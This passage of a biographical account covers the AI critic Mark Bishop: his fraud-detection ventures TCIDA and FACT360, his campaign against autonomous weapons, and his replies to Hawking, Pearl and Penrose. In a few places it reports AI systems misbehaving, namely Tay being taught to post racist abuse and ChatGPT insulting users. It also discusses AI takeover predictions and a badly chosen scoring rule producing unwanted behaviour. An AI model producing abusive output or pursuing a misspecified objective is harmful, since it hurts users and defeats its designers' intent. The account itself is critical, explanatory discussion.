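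Goldsmiths reports that fraud fell by more than 90 per cent in the first three months and that the project received the partnership scheme's top rating. This is the strongest result in Bishop's applied work, but Goldsmiths does not give the number of frauds beforehand or a comparison with a similar site. Three months also gave fraudsters little time to adapt.

In March 2015 Tungsten and Goldsmiths set up the research centre TCIDA as a joint venture, with Bishop as academic director. The centre's chairman, Phil Ashdown, had been chief executive of Tungsten's bank. Tungsten Corporation told the stock exchange in *Tungsten Centre for Intelligent Data Analytics* (2015) that the centre would support three senior professors, fund doctoral and postdoctoral research, and begin delivering software within 18 months. Bishop called the funding "a very large grant" on Pondering AI, but neither Tungsten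 nor Goldsmiths stated the amount when they announced the centre.

The plan for the first two years included four products:

- a framework for organising and analysing Tungsten's data
- a faster system behind its analytics service, working in close to real time
- a replacement for SmartAlec, its program for matching company records
- a tool to score suppliers' creditworthiness, which would help Tungsten price its early payments to them

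Tungsten's commercial priorities soon changed, and the centre moved from analytics and credit risk to concentrate on the SmartAlec replacement. The task was similar to the syringe problem, but involved matching companies instead of products. When a new customer brings a list of suppliers, the software has to work out which of them Tungsten already has on file, possibly under a slightly different name. Goldsmiths describes the new version, SmartAlec4, as "significantly more accurate" and says it gets suppliers onto the network faster, but gives no measurements.

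The centre's project page also lists much older work, including some results that Bishop's biographies leave out. He and his colleagues developed a way to discard unpromising routes for spacecraft that use the gravity of planets to gain speed, making the search more than a million times smaller. The method was deterministic, so it did not use SDS. The page also gives a success rate of about 70 per cent for the 1992 eye-finding system on unfamiliar features, somewhat higher than al-Rifaie and Bishop's figure.

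By 2018 the centre had dropped its sponsor's name. The Karel Čapek Center, a Czech research institute where Bishop was a fellow, listed him that year as director of "The Centre for Intelligent Data Analytics", which kept the initials TCIDA. When and why the name changed is unclear.

### The founding of FACT360

In March 2018 TCIDA began a two-year project on insider threats, meaning employees who misuse a company's data by accident or on purpose. They are hard to catch because their jobs give them legitimate access. The partners were Oxford University and two firms, deep360 and Harrman Cyber. Former staff of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, advised the project. Goldsmiths put the budget at between £840,000 and £1.26 million.

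FACT360, a company with the same aim, followed as the project was due to end. It was incorporated on 6 March 2020, according to Endole's *Fact360 Limited*, which reproduces official company data. Bishop and its co-founder Paddy Lawton have described its origins differently. Bishop said on Pondering AI that his "entire staff left en masse" to start the company and that he then left academia to join them, which fits his retirement from Goldsmiths in 2020. In IT Security Guru's *Next Gen Spotlights* (2026), Lawton said that he had sold a company called Spend360 and was looking for a way to predict fraud when he met Bishop, who told him about the research. He dated this to "three or four years ago", which is too recent, because the company was by then almost six years old.

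The two stories are compatible if Lawton brought business experience to a team that already existed. The Companies House register entry *FACT360 LIMITED* lists Lawton as a director from the company's first day and John Howroyd as one from April 2020 to August 2023. A J. Howroyd wrote a 2007 paper with Danicic. If this is the same man, the register supports Bishop's account of a team with roots at Goldsmiths.

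The register does not list Bishop as a director, but Innovate UK Business Connect's *CyberASAP Alumni Insights* (2022) describes him as "the man behind Fact 360". CyberASAP is a government-funded programme that helps academics turn security research into products. Bishop's team completed the first phase but did not win a place in the second, which would have funded a working product. In Innovate UK KTN's *CyberASAP Case Studies Summer 2021* (2021), he said they had been "pretty devastated", but that the company had since found its first paying customers. The company had also licensed software from another academic team, so not all of its technology came from Goldsmiths.

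We Make Future's undated biography lists Bishop as FACT360's Chief Scientific Adviser, and he was still advising the company when he spoke to Pondering AI in about early 2023. It is unclear whether he still held the post in 2026. In February 2026, Lawton mentioned him only as the professor whose research had started the company, and AbeBooks' biography, which lists a book from 2025, does not mention FACT360.

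### What the software looks for

Lawton traced the method to 1939 and Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Codebreakers there could learn from enemy radio traffic before they could read it, by noting which stations were in contact and how often. FACT360 applies the same idea to a company's emails, chats and calls. It builds a network in which each person is a point and each exchange of messages is a link, then follows how the links change over time.

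Two traders who normally exchange a couple of messages a week might send each other twenty just before each of three unusual deals. Their total message counts may look normal even though the link between them has changed. Andy Slater, FACT360's commercial director, gave a similar example in Artificial Lawyer's *Fact360* (2022) and said that investigators can move backwards and forwards through the network to see when a change began. The software also measures "prestige", a person's importance in the network. A chief executive may score low because he rarely writes to junior staff, while a junior employee at the centre of a conspiracy may stand out.

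Bishop and Lawton disagree about whether FACT360 examines the content of messages. Bishop said on Pondering AI that it finds facts by "analyzing conversations and email messages". Lawton said in 2026 that it looks at communications but is "not looking at what's being said", and therefore breaks no privacy laws. Slater's account supports Bishop's, describing a system that in 2022 took in emails, chats and transcribed calls, and used language analysis to sort them by topic and infer meaning from context.

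They may have been describing different versions. Lawton said the product had been on the market for 18 to 24 months, which puts its launch in 2024, well after the first customers Bishop mentioned. Leaving out the content would make the software less intrusive but would not settle the legal question, because a record of who contacts whom is still personal data under UK law.

No independent test of FACT360's accuracy appears to have been published. Slater named the law firm Quinn Emanuel as a client, Bishop called the technology "world-beating", and Lawton said an Australian company, Core Integrity, was distributing it. These statements come from people with a stake in the company, and a customer's interest is weak evidence that the software finds the right people.

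False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty, since people also change whom they write to when they join a project or get a new manager. In a company of 10,000 people, ten of whom are committing fraud, software that flagged nine of the ten and only 1 per cent of everyone else would still flag about 100 innocent people, more than nine in ten of those it picked out. That could help investigators who already suspect a crime decide where to look first. Using the software to monitor a whole workforce would be much riskier, and by 2022 FACT360 was also offering measures of staff wellbeing. A fair test would run the software on old cases, without any information about who was guilty, and count the innocent people it flagged as well as the culprits.

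The company remained very small. According to Endole, it had one employee in the year to March 2024, £5,280 in the bank and debts that exceeded its assets by about £113,000. These accounts don't suggest wide commercial success, although a small company can have a good product.

### Other industry work

According to We Make Future, Bishop also developed AI for human resources with UKRI, the UK's public research funder, and investigated AI in colour physics with the American paint company Sherwin-Williams. It gives no dates or results for either project, and no other public source appears to describe the Sherwin-Williams work.

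The colour work does continue a long-standing interest. Paint and dye makers need to know which pigments, in what amounts, will produce a given colour. The usual method, Kubelka-Munk theory, starts from the share of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength, R. For an opaque layer, the ratio of light absorbed to light scattered is

K/S = (1 − R)² / 2R.

Each pigment contributes to absorption and scattering in proportion to its concentration, so a computer can search for a mixture that gives the right ratio at every wavelength. The theory doesn't apply to every material. In an earlier project, Bishop's group instead trained neural networks to imitate professional colourists' choices.

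## Public roles and the dispute over AI risk, 2010 to 2026

The AISB elected Bishop as its chair in 2010. The society began in 1964 as a study group of the British Computer Society and became independent ten years later. According to its *Who are we?*, the AISB is the largest AI society in the UK and the oldest in the world, with members from universities and industry.

Bishop told Pondering AI that his election was one of the "great big ironies" of his career, because he was already a well-known critic of what AI could achieve. It was less odd than it sounds, because the second half of the society's name, "the simulation of behaviour", describes weak AI, which Bishop accepted, and philosophers had long taken part in the society's meetings. In October 2008 he had organised an AISB symposium at Reading on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer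 and tries to tell which is which. Andrew (2009), in *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, describes the symposium's purpose as a formal academic critique of the issues around the test.

His term ended in 2014, the year the AISB held its fiftieth-anniversary convention at Goldsmiths. One of the main speakers was the biologist Humberto Maturana, who had introduced the idea of autopoiesis with Varela. That year the society also took over the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest in which no program had yet fooled half the judges.

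### Autonomous weapons

While he was chair, Bishop joined the organising committee of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. ICRAC (2013) describes the campaign as a global coalition, launched in London in April 2013, that wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons before they came into use.

A month after the launch, *New Scientist* interviewed Bishop about the campaign (Makin, 2013, *Stop Killer Robots*). He defined autonomous weapons as systems in which no human can choose the precise target and intervene in the final decision to attack. He said some already existed, such as the Phalanx gun, which defends US Navy ships automatically, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that seeks out and destroys radar stations. He expected more because an enemy can hijack a remote-controlled drone and because autonomous systems cost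 less to run.

Bishop doubted that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, he lists three duties they would have to meet: telling combatants from civilians, responding in proportion, and judging when force is necessary. He borrows an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier recognises her fear and holds fire, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

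The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that robots might judge more calmly than soldiers who are grieving or want revenge. Bishop told Makin that this is true only if robots can reliably make the necessary distinctions. That is a fair answer, but it makes the dispute about reliability. If a machine proved better than soldiers at recognising civilians, this legal objection would be much weaker, whether or not the machine understood what a child was.

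His other worry was escalation. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of *The Making of a Fly* above $23 million on Amazon. As instructed by their owners, one program kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its own about 27 per cent higher, so every round of changes raised both. Bishop feared that armed robots on the two sides of the Korean border could similarly turn a minor incursion into a nuclear crisis. The South Korean guns in the news report he quotes were stationary, and people operated them from a command centre, so that danger would arise only if both sides removed the operators.

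He also cited a Soviet false alarm in 1983, when an officer decided that a warning of incoming missiles was a mistake. Bishop wrongly placed it during the military exercise Able Archer, which took place about six weeks later. The case still supports his point, because a person overruled the machine.

Bishop wanted a treaty against deploying autonomous weapons but not against developing the technology, which also had civilian uses such as self-driving cars. According to *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), a statement by the campaign group Article 36, the British government told the UN Human Rights Council that existing rules were sufficient and that it did not support a ban.

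Bishop's part in the diplomacy is known mainly from his own biographies. ICRAC lists him as chair of a 2013 meeting on autonomous weapons held by UNESCO and Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned with arms control, and as a participant in UN sessions in Geneva in 2014 and 2015. The 2014 session was the first multilateral meeting on these weapons. *M3*, a 2017 conference announcement from The Register, adds a session in 2016. We Make Future also credits him with advising the UN, the European Commission and the British government on AI policy, but gives no details.

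### The reply to Hawking

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI, once developed, could redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". In his *New Scientist* article *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop (2014) replied that Hawking was wrong to think computers would match every human faculty, but right that they might threaten humanity's future.

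Bishop had heard the prediction before from Kevin Warwick, his former boss at Reading. In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, Warwick wrote that robots already had the brain power of an insect. He expected robots with the brain power of a cat next, then machines as intelligent as people, which would take over.

Predictions like these assume that a program can reproduce every human mental ability, including the ability to design better AI systems, which would start a runaway process. Bishop rejected this assumption. He used the Chinese Room argument to claim that computers lack understanding, the Dancing with Pixies argument to claim that they lack consciousness, and Penrose's argument to claim that they lack mathematical insight. In the longer version of his reply, Bishop called this shortfall a "humanity gap" and predicted that a person working with an AI system would always be more powerful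 than the system alone. He added that a robot has no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to subjugate anyone unless an engineer had programmed it to.

The main objection is that danger depends on what a system can do, not on whether it understands anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined superintelligence by performance in *Superintelligence*, published earlier in 2014, and left open whether it would be conscious. Searle's thought experiment supports this objection. If the man in the room could answer questions about military strategy as well as he answers those about stories, his failure to understand them would not make his answers any less dangerous. Dancing with Pixies is about feeling, so it sets no limit on performance either. Only Penrose's argument would set such a limit, so Bishop's case against Hawking depends on it far more than on the other two.

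Bishop's point about goals has a similar weakness. He told Pondering AI about a fellow student at Reading whose six-legged robot had apparently taught itself to walk using a genetic algorithm. When Bishop looked at the rule for scoring its movements, he saw that the robot was bound to walk eventually, and concluded that it had decided nothing for itself. But the student had not specified how the robot should move its legs. A badly chosen scoring rule would have led just as surely to behaviour the student didn't want, and a powerful system could do harm in that way without wanting anything.

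Bishop accepted part of this, agreeing at the end of his 2014 article that AI might pose an existential threat without ever becoming more intelligent than people. The Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy took a milder position in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He argued that the threat comes from machines that are "too dumb", and that it is to individuals but not to humanity as a whole.

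In 2016 Bishop discussed these questions with Murray Shanahan, Professor of Cognitive Robotics at Imperial College, on BBC Radio 4's *Agree to Differ*. Their subjects included whether machines could think for themselves or be conscious. Shanahan gives the date as 20 April in *Outreach*. According to his We Make Future speaker biography, the only source for this claim, Bishop received a one-year residential fellowship at the University of Notre Dame in the United States in 2017.

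### The answer to Judea Pearl

Bishop's best-known paper circulated as a preprint in 2020 and appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Psychology* in January 2021. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, answers Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl thought AI made mistakes because deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was "just curve fitting". He described three levels of reasoning, which he called the ladder of causation:

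- **Association** finds patterns in data. People who take aspirin probably have more headaches than people who don't, because a headache is a reason to take one.
- **Intervention** predicts the effect of an action, such as taking an aspirin for a headache. The pattern alone would give the wrong answer, so this needs a model of what causes what.
- **Counterfactual reasoning** deals with questions such as whether a headache that has gone would have gone without the aspirin.

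Pearl put most machine learning on the lowest level. He proposed a "mini Turing test", in which a machine receives a simple story in coded form and answers causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old could. He believed that programs using causal diagrams could pass this test.

Bishop replied that a program with a causal diagram is still a program, so the Chinese Room argument applies to it too. He valued Pearl's mathematics and expected it to be useful in engineering, but he thought AI had a more basic problem because computers don't understand anything, including causes.

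Bishop gave several examples of AI going wrong. Researchers had made small changes to a toy turtle that led an image classifier to label it a rifle from every angle they tested. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day users had taught it to post racist abuse. Bishop argued that people still recognise the turtle because they know what turtles are. That may be true, but the Chinese Room argument cannot explain the errors. In the room, Searle gives perfect answers while understanding nothing, so how well a system performs is not evidence for or against his argument.

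Later tests of language models bear more on Pearl's view than on Bishop's. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared people with four models on problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. If rain or a sprinkler could have wet the grass, learning that it rained makes the sprinkler a less likely explanation. GPT-4o and Claude reasoned this way, but Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. The problems specified which causes led to which effects, so they did not test whether a model could discover causes for itself. *Causal Parrots* (2023), which cites Bishop, attributes such abilities to language models repeating causal facts that people have already written down.

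In June 2026, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* responded to Bishop more directly. It quotes his claim that no computational system will ever fully grasp human meaning, and accepts that his "humanity gap" may be unbridgeable. But it rejects the word "stupid", arguing that the word treats a machine as a person, just as "intelligent" does.

By May 2026, Bishop's paper had 123,780 views and 127 citations, or about one citation for every thousand views.

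### Penrose's argument about mathematical insight

Penrose's argument concerns computations that never stop. Suppose a computer searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. It will search for ever, and a mathematician can prove this without running the program. Now suppose that a single procedure, A, contained every method mathematicians have for proving that a computation never stops, and that A never made a mistake. The version in Bishop runs as follows:

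1. Number all the computations that take a single number as input, and write C(p, n) for computation p working on the number n. A(p, n) stops only if it has established that C(p, n) never stops.
2. Let p and n be the same number. If A(n, n) stops, then C(n, n) never stops.
3. A(n, n) now depends on one number, so it is itself on the list. Suppose that it is computation k, so that A(n, n) is the same as C(k, n).
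4. Let n be k. A(k, k) and C(k, k) are then one and the same computation.
5. From step 2, if C(k, k) stops, then it never stops. That is a contradiction, so C(k, k) never stops.
6. A(k, k) is the same computation, so it never stops either, and A never establishes the fact that step 5 has just proved.

The mathematician therefore knows something that A cannot establish, although A was supposed to contain all the mathematician's methods. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound, and that human understanding must involve something no computer can do.

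Bishop's account mistakenly defines A as a procedure that stops if and only if the other computation never stops. No such procedure could exist, because A(k, k) would have to stop exactly when it did not. The argument needs only the weaker assumption that if A stops, the other computation never does.

The usual objection is that step 5 depends on A being sound. A computer can also prove that if A is sound, then C(k, k) never stops. To conclude that C(k, k) never stops, the mathematician has to know that A is sound, and A is supposed to describe the mathematician's own reasoning. People make mistakes, and even if human reasoning were a sound procedure, it might be too complicated for anyone to recognise as one. Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction, even if minds are not computers.

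Penrose had further arguments about how an unknowable procedure could have evolved or been built, but Bishop left them out as beyond the scope of his paper. He also declined to assess the many criticisms. He quoted the philosopher John Burgess's remark that logicians do not agree on where the fallacy lies, but that disagreement is weak evidence that Penrose's argument succeeds.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. If mathematical insight means the ability to solve important problems that have defeated mathematicians, this result refutes Bishop's claim that computers lack it.

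The result is compatible with Penrose's formal argument, which concludes only that each sound procedure misses some truths, such as the fact about C(k, k). A computer could still prove any number of difficult theorems. The result also does not show that the model understood its proof in Searle's sense, or felt anything when it found it. But the limit Penrose described does not prevent a machine from doing better research than any mathematician. Such a machine could also make wrong guesses and check them afterwards, as people do. Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems of this kind do not restrict machines that are allowed to make mistakes.

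### ChatGPT and Bishop's predictions

In his Pondering AI interview, from about early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Bishop said that language models "don't understand anything", even when they pass a bar exam. He attributed their success partly to the enormous amount of human writing and labour used to train them. Yet he was astonished that a system built to continue text could also summarise *War and Peace* or write working computer code. He wanted philosophers to investigate how so much human knowledge could be reproduced without understanding.

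Bishop thought it predictable that users would get offensive answers out of ChatGPT, as they had with Tay. He also mentioned that Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had found odd strings of text that ChatGPT could not repeat. When asked to, it sometimes insulted the user or defined a different word. This happened because the strings had their own entries in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text, though Bishop took it as evidence that the model did not understand language.

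Bishop most feared large-scale disinformation. Google ranks a page partly by how many reputable pages link to it. He imagined a hostile government using a language model to write thousands of believable pages that linked to one another, so that someone searching for information about a vaccine would find a conspiracy theory first. He said the web could become "a big open sewer", though he hoped he was letting his imagination run away with him. He also expected AI to make many wealthy people wealthier while most poor people stayed poor. Neither fear depends on whether machines understand anything, so he was judging AI by its effects, as Hawking had.

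Bishop's predictions about what AI could do have had mixed results. In the 2020 preprint, he wrote that chatbots would always be prone to behaviour like Tay's, and the offensive answers he described in 2023 fit that prediction. He also thought it significant that the average conversation with XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular Chinese chatbot, had stayed at 23 turns for years. This was weak evidence, because the length of a chat depends on what the user wants, and he admitted in a note that many human conversations are shorter.

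In the same preprint, Bishop predicted that without genuine understanding, machines would remain unable to move knowledge smoothly from one field to another. By 2023 he was describing a single kind of model that could translate, summarise and program. He could reply that this is not the seamless transfer he meant, but his prediction was about what machines can do, and by that measure it has held up badly.

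He ended the paper by quoting someone close to the self-driving car company Waymo, who said in 2018 that "the edge cases are endless". Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, three months before the journal published the paper.

Bishop returned to the subject of autonomy in a 2025 book, *Driving Intelligence – The Green Book: routes to autonomy*. AbeBooks names his co-author as Gabriel Seibreth, probably a misspelling of Gabriel Seiberth, a German consultant to the car industry. Bishop's position on consciousness had not changed by 2026, when he and Nasuto again argued that running a program could not produce it.
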